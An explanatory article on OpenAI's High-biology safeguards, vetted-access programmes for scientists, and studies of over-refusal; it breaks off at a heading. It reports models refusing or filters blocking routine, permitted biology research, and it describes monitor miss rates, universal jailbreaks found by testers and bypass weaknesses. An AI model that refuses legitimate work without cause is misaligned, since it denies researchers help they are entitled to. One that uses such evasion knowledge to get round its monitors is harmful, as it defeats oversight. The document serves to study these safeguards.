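# Vetted access for life-science researchers under OpenAI's High biology safeguards

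## Why OpenAI limits biology help and promised exceptions

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, gives the public less help with laboratory biology than its models could provide. Someone who asks how a vaccine trains the immune system gets a full explanation, but someone who asks for step-by-step bench instructions on modifying a virus should get a general answer or a refusal. Since July 2025 the company has tied this policy to a formal designation, High capability in biology, for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a biological or chemical threat. It has also promised a less restricted service, called trusted access, to scientists at institutions it has checked. By autumn 2026 the company had turned that promise into several programmes with different applicants and terms.

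### Dual-use biology

Knowledge or a method is dual-use when it serves medicine and research but could also help someone make a weapon. For example, many flu vaccine manufacturers routinely grow the influenza virus in bulk, kill it and put the remains into vaccines that protect millions of people. Someone who meant harm would want the same general skill but apply it to something else, so the method alone is not enough to tell whether its user means harm.

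An AI model that can explain and troubleshoot work in any area of biology raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025) that the abilities that speed up drug discovery, such as reasoning over biological data and guiding laboratory experiments, could also help people with minimal expertise recreate biological threats. It added that such people still need laboratories and sensitive materials, but that this barrier is not absolute.

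OpenAI distinguishes dual-use biology from weaponization assistance, which is help with making or using a weapon and has little or no legitimate purpose. It blocks weaponization assistance for everyone, vetted or not, so its promised exceptions cover only dual-use biology.

### The High threshold

The High designation comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for AI abilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The second version, dated 15 April 2025, covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets two thresholds in each area, High and Critical.

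A model reaches High in biology when it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so the term seems to fit a science graduate without specialist training better than a random member of the public. Help is "counterfactual" if it goes beyond what the person could have done with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI is concerned about more frequent terrorist attacks by non-state groups using familiar agents.

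A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can carry out the full production of a biological threat through connected equipment without human intervention. OpenAI commits to halting further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. It does not have to halt development of a High model, and may release one once the safeguards are in place.

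Nobody can test the High threshold directly, since that would mean watching novices try to make weapons. OpenAI uses indirect tests instead. Some are automated question sets, each with a warning score set in advance. Others, such as probing by outside experts or laboratory studies, take longer. The company runs the tests on model versions that almost never refuse, to learn what a determined attacker might extract. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, weighs the results and recommends a designation. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which a board committee can review and the board can reverse. Outside specialists may advise, but only OpenAI employees and board members make the decisions.

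A High designation is a judgement based on proxies. OpenAI acknowledged in its June post that its assessments rest on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would make a biological weapon and cannot definitively predict real-world misuse.

### What a High designation requires

Once OpenAI treats a model as High in biology, the framework requires the company to protect the model against theft with security controls of a set standard, and to have safeguards against misuse in place before anyone outside the company can use it. The Safety Advisory Group must then judge whether those safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

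The framework allows OpenAI to make that case in more than one way:

- **Robustness:** users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, for instance because it refuses and withstands attempts to trick it.
- **Usage monitoring:** the company detects and stops misuse before it reaches an unacceptable scale.
- **Trust-based access:** the people who get the model will not use it to cause severe harm. Identity checks, established customer relationships and special usage rules can support this claim.

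At least one of these claims must cover each plausible route to harm. OpenAI can therefore reduce the risk by restricting what the model answers or who receives the answers. From April 2025, the design included access for vetted scientists as one of the recognised safeguards.

OpenAI may also adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably capable model without comparable protections. To do so, it must announce the change publicly, find no meaningful increase in overall risk and stay more protective than the competitor.

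### The announcement of June 2025

When OpenAI published its post on 18 June 2025, none of its released models was designated High. The company expected upcoming models to reach that level and said it would not wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough.

OpenAI wrote that its models would "err on the side of caution" for the general public. On dual-use subjects such as virology, immunology and genetic engineering, they would offer high-level insights that an expert could build on but withhold enough detail to keep a novice from misusing the answer. The company singled out step-by-step instructions and help with troubleshooting experiments as risky in the wrong hands, though working laboratory scientists are likely to want both. Early versions of these measures were already running on models such as o3, which was below the High threshold, so researchers faced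 some of the limits before the formal High designation.

Near the end of the post, OpenAI said it was developing protocols to give vetted institutions access to "maximally helpful models" for purposes including diagnostics, medical countermeasures and new testing methods. It gave no starting date or vetting criteria, and it did not say whether individual scientists could qualify.

### Two precautionary designations

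The first High designation followed a month later, on 17 July 2025, when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web, runs code and carries out multi-step tasks. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the release, OpenAI said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had chosen the designation as a precaution. It argued that earlier models were already close to the High threshold and that a series of small improvements could take a model past it.

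The test results fit that description of a borderline case. ChatGPT agent did better than OpenAI's earlier models on 108 questions about faults in published laboratory protocols, but scored below the 42% median of 19 scientists with doctorates. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found it roughly level with o3 on most tasks and better on those that required gathering material from many sources. SecureBio thought this ability would be particularly useful to a malicious user. Seven outside experts thought it gave substantial help to graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

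OpenAI also gave people without biology training two quizzes on hazardous agents, one with ChatGPT agent and one with only ordinary resources such as search engines. On one subject, average scores were 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, they were 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it. These results are weak evidence about the model's underlying danger because participants used the product with its safeguards and OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect.

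Press coverage was blunter than OpenAI's system card. Semafor's headline, *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), presented the danger as a fact, but OpenAI had said only that it could not rule it out.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI did the same with GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) treats gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length before it answers, as High in biology, and repeats almost word for word that the company lacked definitive evidence. OpenAI also extended the safeguards to the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini. GPT-5 was the first model designated High that OpenAI offered through its API, which lets outside developers build a model into their own software. A laboratory running its own tools on GPT-5's thinking models now met the same limits as a person using ChatGPT.

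OpenAI repeated its June promise in the system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. In the first, it said it was building a programme for vetted customers in areas such as biodefence and the life sciences, whose version would answer dual-use questions in detail but still block weaponization assistance. In the GPT-5 card, it described the programme in nearly the same words and named it the Life Science Research Special Access Program. In each case, OpenAI would review an applicant's biosafety and security controls and intended use.

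The argument for restricting biology help without proof of danger is that if a model can help novices create biological threats, OpenAI might not get confirmation until there is an attack. But if the model can't, the restriction prevents little harm, and scientists still lose detailed answers. The weaker the evidence for the High designation, the more the policy's fairness depends on whether the promised exceptions work.

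### The same question from two people

The text a user sends to a model can't establish whether they work in a vaccine laboratory or want to hurt people, since anyone can write "I am a virologist." An answer precise enough to rescue a stalled vaccine experiment may also help someone past an obstacle in making a biological weapon.

OpenAI previously trained its models either to help fully or to refuse outright, depending on whether the safety policy allowed the request. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI called that approach brittle when a user's intent is unclear and especially ill-suited to fields such as biology, where a general answer may be safe but a detailed one may not be. With GPT-5 it moved to safe completion, which trains the model to give the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy. This approach judges the content of the answer instead of relying on a guess about the user.

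This approach helps a student with a textbook question, who gets an answer where an older model might have refused. It helps a specialist much less. A model that evaluates only the answer has to limit everyone, including a virologist with twenty years of experience, to the amount of detail OpenAI considers safe for a stranger. OpenAI has openly accepted this drawback. In the ChatGPT agent card, it said that its policy was more likely to over-refuse harmless questions than to let dangerous content through. On its help page *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, it acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers".

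Vetting gives OpenAI facts about a user that it cannot get from the conversation. Applicants use the form in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* to provide a verifiable identity, an organisational affiliation and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. OpenAI says this information helps it distinguish credible life-science users from "actors without a legitimate scientific need".

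OpenAI's concern about biological misuse extends beyond the novices in its definition of High. That definition supports exceptions for experienced virologists, because detailed help should add less to what they could already do. But in the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI also described a second route to harm, in which a model directly helps experts create, modify and deploy known biological threats, and said it had guarded against this route too. Since the people who qualify for vetted access are mostly experts, proof of competence is not enough. The vetting also has to provide some assurance about their intentions and about who else could use their accounts.

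### Restrictions and access routes in late 2026

The cautious default now reaches people who pay nothing. In August 2026 OpenAI replaced the everyday ChatGPT model for free and paying users alike and, in the system card for that update, treated both new models as High in biology and chemistry. Several routes lead to fuller answers:

- The Life Science Research Special Access Program serves select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI.
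- Trusted Access for Biology Research lets vetted organisations use OpenAI's mainline models, meaning its general-purpose ones, for biology.
- GPT-Rosalind is a specialised life-science model. It went to select enterprise customers in April 2026, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), and has been open to eligible organisations worldwide since 11 September, according to an update in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026).
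- Rosalind Biodefense, the subject of OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, has since May 2026 offered trusted access to vetted developers of biodefence tools and to government partners.
- The Rosalind Academic Plan, which the company introduced on 15 October 2026 in OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, sponsors access for eligible university laboratories.

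OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, the newest model in the Rosalind family, on 30 October 2026 to approved organisations only. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights, the numerical parameters that determine a model's behaviour, as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, and received no additional training. The two differ in the limits on their answers and in who may use them. GPT-Rosalind-6 still refuses requests for help with making biological weapons.

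The rules behind these limits and exceptions may change soon. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). When OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6 about ten weeks later, it still used the existing levels and classed the model as High in biology, one step below Critical.

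## How an ordinary user's biology request is screened

Suppose a postdoctoral researcher at a vaccine laboratory asks ChatGPT why her cultures of a respiratory virus keep giving poor yields and how to change her procedure. She has no vetted access, so her request goes through the same checks as any ordinary user's. The model's training limits what it will write. A fast filter picks out conversations about biology and passes them to a slower model, which determines whether she may see the answer. If she keeps asking, OpenAI may review her account.

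OpenAI introduced this system in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, its first High model. By September 2026 it had added new filters and new ways of dealing with suspicious accounts but kept the basic order of checks.

### Three categories of biology content

The checks share one classification of biology content, which OpenAI set out in the ChatGPT agent card. The company derived it from a threat model, a detailed account of who might misuse its models, how, and where a model could help them. With outside specialists in biosecurity and virology, it worked through how an attacker might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus. OpenAI considered the most important steps to be those that attackers cannot skip, that different kinds of attacker share, and that AI could help with a lot.

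The classification has three main categories:

- Biological weaponization is the help that OpenAI blocks for everyone. Its examples are evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders and making an attack more effective.
- High-risk dual-use biology is any help that meaningfully advances the design, modification, growth, stabilisation or deployment of a self-replicating biological agent, such as a virus or bacterium.
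- Low-risk dual-use biology consists of general explanations and overviews that would not directly equip someone to run a laboratory experiment, do computational research or obtain materials for genetic engineering.

The amount of detail in an answer can change its category. Explaining how respiratory viruses multiply inside cells is low-risk. Diagnosing why the postdoc's cultures are failing and suggesting changes to make at the bench is high-risk regardless of her reasons, because it would help her grow a virus.

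The definitions leave some cases unclear. Taken literally, the high-risk definition would cover a good deal of routine work in teaching laboratories, because harmless laboratory bacteria also replicate. Instructions for purifying a harmless enzyme fit neither definition, since they involve no self-replicating agent but would directly help someone run an experiment. OpenAI acknowledged that experts do not fully agree on where to draw the lines in dual-use biology, and that some high-risk content may get through as a result.

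### What the model writes

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all requests for weaponization assistance and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. The postdoc's request falls under the dual-use rule, so the model can discuss in general terms why virus cultures fail but should leave out the specific corrections she wants.

Safe completion, which OpenAI adopted with GPT-5, suits the dual-use rule. OpenAI compared gpt-5-thinking with o3, which it had trained to refuse, and also ran controlled experiments. It reported that safe completion made answers safer, especially to dual-use prompts, made failures less severe, and made answers substantially more helpful overall. Because the gain in helpfulness is not specific to biology, it is weak evidence that biologists in particular get more out of the newer models.

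OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent's training without any filters, using two sets of difficult prompts. Testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety wrote one set to try to extract forbidden material. On these prompts, 87.9% of the model's answers were safe, up from 77.9% for o4-mini, an earlier model below the High threshold. On the other set, which resembled risky requests from real users, the figures were 96.9% and 90.5%. OpenAI says its other safeguards are meant to catch the remaining unsafe answers.

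The 2025 test counted a refusal and a careful general answer as equally safe, so a model that refused every biology question would have scored perfectly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) report separate scores for harmless requests, where 1 is perfect. The three GPT-5.6 models, from most to least capable, are Sol, Terra and Luna. The test prompts came from synthetic data, expert testers and real use, and OpenAI again scored the models without their filters.

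| Type of request | What the score measures | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk | Safe answers | 0.900 | 0.961 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual-use | Safe answers | 0.921 | 0.955 | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Harmless | No over-refusal | 0.848 | 0.696 | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

GPT-5.4 refused about 30% of the harmless requests, twice the rate of GPT-5.2, while its scores on the risky ones rose. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only about 1% of the harmless requests, but OpenAI acknowledged that it was slightly less safe than GPT-5.5. Astra has the best safety scores of the five models and refuses about 2% of the harmless requests. A biologist with harmless questions could therefore have been refused much more often by one model than by another.

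"Harmless" in this test means harmless under OpenAI's policy, and OpenAI describes these prompts as low-risk work involving advanced biology. The postdoc's question is dual-use, so a vague reply to her counts as safe rather than as over-refusal. The scores measure how accurately a model follows the policy, not how much the policy hinders scientists.

### The topical classifier

Besides relying on the model's training, OpenAI ran two automated filters on all ChatGPT agent traffic. The filters scanned the user's message, the model's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

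The topical classifier is a fast filter that determines only whether content concerns biology. If it does, the content goes on to the reasoning monitor. This saves effort because most conversations have nothing to do with biology and don't need a slow, careful reading.

OpenAI reports recall and precision for each filter. Recall is the share of the items a filter should flag that it does flag. Precision is the share of the items it flags that it should have flagged. Flagging more items can raise a filter's recall, but it usually lowers precision because the filter also flags more items it shouldn't.

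OpenAI set the topical classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content in a sample resembling real traffic. Its recall was 0.960 and its precision was 0.737. For every 1,000 biology items, the classifier therefore sends 960 to the reasoning monitor and misses 40, and it also sends about 343 unrelated items. Favouring recall makes sense at this stage because missed content can skip the monitor altogether, while mistaken referrals do little harm, since the monitor still checks the content before anything is blocked.

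The sample's labels were synthetic, presumably produced by another model, so the scores partly reflect how well the classifier agrees with an automatic labeller.

### The reasoning monitor

The reasoning monitor is a model that determines which of the three categories, if any, each biology answer belongs to, and therefore whether the user may see it. If ChatGPT agent has given the postdoc more detail than it was trained to give, the monitor is supposed to block the answer.

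OpenAI tested the monitor on deliberately hard examples. Some were jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. Others were on the border between high-risk and low-risk dual-use biology. Biology experts labelled every example by hand and checked their judgements against each other. The monitor had a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647.

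OpenAI said in a note to these results that it had "put safety first by optimizing for high recall", even if that lowered precision. It accepted that its safeguards would "sometimes accidentally prevent safe uses of the product".

If the two filters' misses were unrelated, together they would stop about 80% of risky answers (0.960 × 0.838). On the experts' prompts, the model alone gave about 121 unsafe answers per 1,000, so by this rough estimate about 24 would reach the user. The real number could be higher, because a trick that works on the model may also work on the monitor. It could also be lower, because the filters scan several points in a conversation and so have more than one chance to catch a risky answer.

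### How many safe answers the monitor blocks

The monitor's precision on the test was 0.647, so roughly one in three of its flags was wrong. For every 1,000 risky items, it catches 838 and misses 162. It also flags about 457 safe items, for a total of about 1,295 flags.

OpenAI's results don't include the number of safe items in the test, so the monitor's exact false-positive rate can't be calculated. The monitor wrongly flagged 457 safe items for every 1,000 risky items in the test. That is a false-positive rate of about 46% if half of the test items were risky, and about 11% if a fifth were. The risky share cannot have been higher than about 69%, because there would then have been fewer than 457 safe items for every 1,000 risky ones.

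Most real users are not trying to make weapons, so risky items must be much rarer in ordinary traffic than in the test. The share of blocks that are correct can be calculated as follows:

correct share = (recall × risky share) ÷ (recall × risky share + false-positive rate × safe share)

If, for example, 1% of 100,000 biology answers were risky, the monitor would catch 838 of the 1,000 risky answers. At a false-positive rate of 46%, it would also block about 45,000 of the 99,000 safe ones, so only about 1.8% of the answers it blocked would be risky.

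The test's error rate greatly overstates the errors that most users are likely to meet. The safe items in the test were hard to tell apart from risky ones because OpenAI chose examples near the boundary and examples that had already caused trouble. A question about photosynthesis or the side effects of a vaccine is much easier to clear. The test was not designed to measure the false-positive rate on ordinary biology answers, and how often the monitor's blocks are correct depends almost entirely on that rate. At 1%, the monitor would wrongly block 990 answers for every 838 it rightly blocked, and 46% of its blocks would be correct. At 0.1%, it would wrongly block only 99, and 89% would be correct.

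The postdoc is worse off than most users. Virologists and microbiologists work close to the border between low-risk and high-risk dual-use biology, so their questions probably resemble OpenAI's hard test cases more than the public's questions do, and the error rate on those questions is probably closer to the one on the test. The next section covers scientists' accounts of how these blocks affect their work.

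### When OpenAI reviews an account

The monitor misses 162 of every 1,000 hard cases, but OpenAI argues that someone planning a biological attack would need far more than one good answer. According to its threat model, the attacker would have to keep probing for weeks or months, risking detection throughout. The company also scans ChatGPT agent conversations for attempts to create a biological threat, using automated systems and human reviewers with expertise in the subject. It can ban the user, look for the same person returning under other accounts and, in extreme cases, notify the police.

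OpenAI tested the enforcement process by running two days of its own testers' traffic through it. The process placed every active tester in the queue for high-risk human review, and staff then banned the accounts. The test showed that the process could catch people openly trying to extract dangerous material. It provides less evidence of how well reviewers could distinguish an attacker from a scientist who asks a long series of awkward but legitimate questions.

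Before releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI also gave 16 outside specialists with relevant doctorates early access to look for ways through the filters. They sent in 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. For those, OpenAI either fixed the weakness or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. The testers also reported 25 cases in which the model had been too cautious with safe biology.

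The UK government's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing. Universal attacks work on many forbidden requests without being adapted to each one. The institute had access to the monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's policy text, which an ordinary attacker would not have. OpenAI said it had patched all seven. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested ChatGPT agent for 40 hours and found three weaknesses that let it bypass some of the defences but not all. It thought ChatGPT agent was more resistant than comparable models, but warned that relying heavily on monitoring could make the monitor a single point of failure.

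OpenAI has since introduced intermediate penalties, and the Astra card lists several: extra monitoring, a stricter blocking setting, a prompt to apply for trusted access, loss of access to advanced biology capabilities, and suspension or a ban. OpenAI may act on dual-use activity when it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation. The company acknowledges that action against whole accounts is "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain" and that its automated systems may flag some valuable work.

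An account's history can also affect the answers its user gets. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, more cautious limit on dual-use biology, which OpenAI can switch on in high-risk situations. Two people who send Astra the same question may now get different amounts of detail if OpenAI has flagged one of them.

### Requests through the API

OpenAI also applies biology filters to API requests from laboratories and software companies. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes these filters as classifiers that block queries deemed potentially hazardous. OpenAI switched them off for SecureBio's tests so that SecureBio could measure what the model could do without them.

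Account reviews are harder for the API because one customer may serve thousands of people. If a company runs a study app on an OpenAI model and one student tries to extract dangerous material, banning the company's account would cut off all the other students. OpenAI therefore lets API customers include a `safety_identifier` field in their requests, which distinguishes one end user from another. OpenAI can then act against that student without cutting off the app's other users.

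If customers leave the identifier field blank, OpenAI has less information for deciding whom to restrict, and an innocent customer is more likely to be restricted because of one user's behaviour. A university that offers its staff a shared research tool has as much reason to use the identifier as a commercial company does.

OpenAI also has to stop a risky answer before the user reads it. Models usually show text to the user as they write it, so a check that runs only at the end may come too late. In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that a summary of ChatGPT agent's reasoning could briefly show prohibited biology content even when filters then blocked the final answer. It thought such summaries were unlikely to contain enough detail to cause harm. With GPT-5.6, it began to pause some answers partway through.

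Identity checks begin when OpenAI prompts a flagged user to apply for trusted access. OpenAI continues to monitor the organisations it approves.

### What changed by GPT-6 Astra

The 2025 design went through one largely undocumented stage before OpenAI changed it substantially. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) has only a short passage on biology safeguards and gives no recall or precision for the monitor. Persistent expert testers could get the model itself to fail. OpenAI reported that its "safety reasoning classifier" identified the high-priority jailbreaks, and that the final system blocked every serious jailbreak OpenAI had verified.

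In July 2026, with GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers to Sol and Terra. Activations are the numerical values inside a model as it processes text, and the classifiers detect patterns in them that can indicate harmful content is coming. When a classifier detects such a pattern, the system pauses the text the user is receiving while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms the danger, the answer ends. Otherwise the text resumes. OpenAI uses this pause only for higher-risk cases, and it has to train the classifiers separately for each model because the patterns differ.

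The first of the two filters that run on every conversation also uses activations. Sol, Terra and Astra each use topical classifiers that read activations, alongside an updated classifier of the older kind, and a flag from any of these classifiers sends the content to the second filter. This should catch more biology than one classifier would, but also refer more content unnecessarily. The second filter, which replaces the reasoning monitor, is a model that OpenAI trained specially for safety decisions. It still sorts answers by risk category and blocks those in the high-risk categories.

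The safeguards vary between models. Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, uses the updated topical classifier and the safety model but has no activation classifiers. OpenAI kept the GPT-5.6 safeguards for the versions of Sol and Luna it added to ChatGPT in August 2026, and did the same for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6's filters, working together on a new set of hard cases, caught 87.7% of risky biology prompts, 89.7% of risky answers and 94.8% overall. The overall figure presumably counts a case as caught if the filters flagged either the prompt or the answer. If misses on prompts and answers were unrelated, checking both would have caught about 98.7%, so some cases appear to be hard to spot from either one.

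The 94.8% cannot be compared directly with the 83.8% from 2025, because OpenAI used different test cases and the older figure covers only the reasoning monitor. OpenAI also gave no precision for GPT-5.6, so it is not possible to recalculate how many safe answers the filters block. It described the reasoning monitor's performance for both GPT-5.6 and Astra as comparable to GPT-5.5's, but the GPT-5.5 card has no biology figure.

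OpenAI reports in the Astra card that SecureBio tested models with their safeguards on, using a set of requests called BioTIER. The set included benign requests and requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, compared with 99% for Sol. An evasive answer counted as a refusal if a panel of models judged that it did not really address the request.

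On BioTIER, Astra refused 4.7% of the benign requests, nearly five times Sol's 1%. If 1% of 100,000 requests were risky, Sol would correctly refuse 662 and wrongly refuse 990, so about 40% of its refusals would be right. Astra would correctly refuse more, 829, but would also wrongly refuse about 4,650 legitimate requests, so about 15% of its refusals would be right. Both shares are much higher than the 1.8% from the 2025 monitor test, though BioTIER measures the whole system on different requests.

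More accurate filters would not solve the postdoc's problem. In the cards for both GPT-5.6 and Astra, OpenAI says its filters restrict some dual-use help that the models themselves would not refuse. Its three biological and chemical examples are improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin, scaling up a restricted process, and troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment.

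## What biologists report being refused

Some of the best evidence that OpenAI's safeguards obstruct legitimate biology comes from OpenAI, which has little reason to exaggerate the problem. Outside researchers have measured how often its models refuse harmless or routine biology work, and their results for the same model range from about 2% to 58%. Scientists and other users have described specific tasks that the safeguards blocked, mostly on OpenAI's forum.

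### OpenAI's own evidence

Outside specialists who tried to get past ChatGPT agent's safeguards in 2025 judged 110 of their 179 submissions unsafe and 69 safe but worth a second look. They reported 25 over-refusals, all among the 69 safe submissions. That is 14% of all submissions and 36% of the safe ones.

Neither percentage measures how often the model refuses harmless questions. OpenAI had asked the testers to score as highly as they could on a checklist of dangerous material, so they found over-refusals by accident, and OpenAI did not report how many harmless questions they asked. They also tested early versions of the filters. But as biosafety specialists, they were well placed to tell a harmless question from a dangerous one.

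OpenAI admits on its help page that its safeguards cause friction for some researchers, but it doesn't say how many or how often. It does publish refusal rates for harmless requests, such as about 8% for GPT-5.5, but it measured them with its filters off, so they leave out answers that the model gave but a filter would have blocked.

### Three benchmarks

In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) measured refusals by the model separately from blocks by the filter. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 "Routine" tasks, each based on published research, and 46 fictional "Red-Team" tasks, each of which conceals a hazard. In one Routine task, the user wants to design peptides that bind to a cobra toxin, which is similar to what antivenom developers do. The researchers gave the tasks to AI agents, which work through a job in many steps using files and software tools. They ran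 every task three times on each of 16 combinations of model and agent software.

OpenAI's API filter blocked 40% of the Routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, and the model itself declined another 4%. This fits OpenAI's later system cards, which say that the filters restrict some help the models would otherwise give.

Nearly all of the 16 combinations refused Routine tasks more often than Red-Team ones. Combinations that refused more Routine tasks also tended to refuse more Red-Team tasks (the correlation was 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues infer that the filters respond more to the wording of a request than to its biology, since the Routine tasks were full of terms such as "pathogen".

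The researchers also asked the agents to decide whether each task should go ahead, rather than carry it out, hoping that a model with more room to reason would judge better. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok models then caught between 14.5% and 19.6% of the Red-Team tasks, up from 13%. But in one set-up GPT-5.5 itself refused 20% of Routine tasks, on top of the 40% that the filter blocked. In that test, the extra reasoning seems to have stopped more legitimate work than hazardous work.

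Wintermute and colleagues argue that the filter is stricter than peer-reviewed journals, which had already published the methods. They don't claim that an ideal agent would accept every Routine task. Many of the tasks are dual-use, so some of the 44% may be OpenAI's policy working as intended.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, studied a narrower field, computational protein design, but controlled the level of risk more closely. They wrote 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. The prompts in a group ask for the same kind of work and differ in the protein involved:

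- a human protein with no biosecurity warnings
- a protein from a pathogen that needs high laboratory containment or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority
- a toxin, or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens

The researchers ran each prompt five times on each of 19 models. GPT-5.5 refused 87.7% of the prompts in the riskiest group, 51.9% in the middle group and 57.9% in the least risky group, which covered human proteins, so risk alone doesn't explain its refusals. GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller model, refused only 4.3% of the human-protein prompts, but it was more permissive in general. On 15 extra prompts that the researchers had written to deserve refusal, it refused only 10.7% of the time, whereas GPT-5.5 refused every time.

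The researchers included programming tasks as a control and expected the models to refuse almost none of them. GPT-5.5 refused 97% across the three risk levels combined. Even if it refused every one in the two riskier groups, it must also have refused about nine in ten of those involving ordinary human proteins.

These figures are imprecise. The 57.9% comes from only 47 harmless prompts, so its margin of error is up to about 14 percentage points either way. The researchers built the prompts from templates, so a single phrase could have triggered many refusals. They also gave every model the same one-line instruction to act as a computational biology assistant. When they varied that instruction for three models from other companies, refusal rates changed by 27 to 87 percentage points. They did not repeat this check on GPT-5.5.

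*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), the SecureBio benchmark that OpenAI used in the Astra card, found almost no over-refusal by OpenAI's models. The study tested 52 models on 144 harmless questions, asking each question ten times. Specialists with doctorates wrote the questions, many of which deliberately touch on risky subjects at a textbook level. Most models answered more than 98%. OpenAI's o3, o3-pro and GPT-5 nano scored between 95.3% and 97.8%, and the larger GPT-5 models, including GPT-5.5, scored about 98% or higher.

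| Study | Harmless or routine prompts | What the prompts ask for | Share GPT-5.5 refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidener and colleagues | 47 | Protein-design work on human proteins | 57.9% |
| Wintermute and colleagues | 61 | Multi-step analyses based on published research | 44% |
| Marshall and colleagues | 144 | Mostly short, conceptual questions | About 2% or less |

### Why the benchmarks disagree

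Differences in the prompts explain much of the gap. BioTIER's harmless questions are generally short and conceptual, the kind that OpenAI's models should answer under its policy. The other two benchmarks contain requests for designs, procedures and working code, which are closer to scientists' daily work and also to what OpenAI wants to withhold. OpenAI's own tests show the same effect. GPT-5.4 refused about 30% of the harmless advanced-biology requests that OpenAI chose, but answered about 98% or more of BioTIER's.

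The studies also differ on which refusals they count as mistakes. BioTIER includes another 398 questions that it says a model should refuse when an ordinary user asks them. It would allow verified scientists with institutional oversight to get answers to 149 of these, which cover dual-use methods such as general virus engineering. If a model refuses to answer one of the 149 for a virologist without vetted access, BioTIER therefore counts the refusal as correct. The benchmark measures how well a model separates safe questions from risky ones, but provides little evidence of how much research is obstructed by where it draws the line between them.

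GPT-5.5's refusal rate on those 398 dual-use questions also changed within weeks, falling from 67.2% in May 2026 to 52.3% on 2 July, when Marshall and colleagues repeated the test with the same prompts and grading. Its answers to the harmless questions barely changed.

A low refusal rate per question can still interrupt a lot of work when an agent carries out a long task, because one block may stop the whole job. The chance of at least one block is:

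chance of interruption = 1 − (1 − chance of a block at each step)^(number of steps)

If the safeguards block 1% of steps, they interrupt about 10% of ten-step tasks. If they block 4.7%, the share of benign BioTIER requests that Astra refused, they interrupt about 38%. These estimates assume that each step is independent. In practice the blocks probably cluster by subject, so the safeguards would interrupt more of a virologist's tasks than estimated and fewer of a plant ecologist's.

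The people who ran these studies may have an interest in the results. American Wetware, LatchBio and Applied Scientific Intelligence, the companies that produced the two benchmarks with high refusal rates, presumably want AI tools that biologists can use. Several AI firms helped pay for BioTIER, although the paper says that funders had no role in designing or writing it.

All three studies found Anthropic's Claude models stricter than OpenAI's. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, refused 76.6% of the human-protein prompts in RefusalBench. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 3.8% of them and still refused 96% of the prompts that should be refused, so a model can block obvious dangers without refusing much harmless work. However, Gemini refused only 17% of the riskiest group of ordinary research prompts, far fewer than GPT-5.5.

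The two studies that found high refusal rates tested no model newer than GPT-5.5, so they can't show whether GPT-5.6 and Astra, which have different filters, block routine research more or less often.

### Scientists who gave their names

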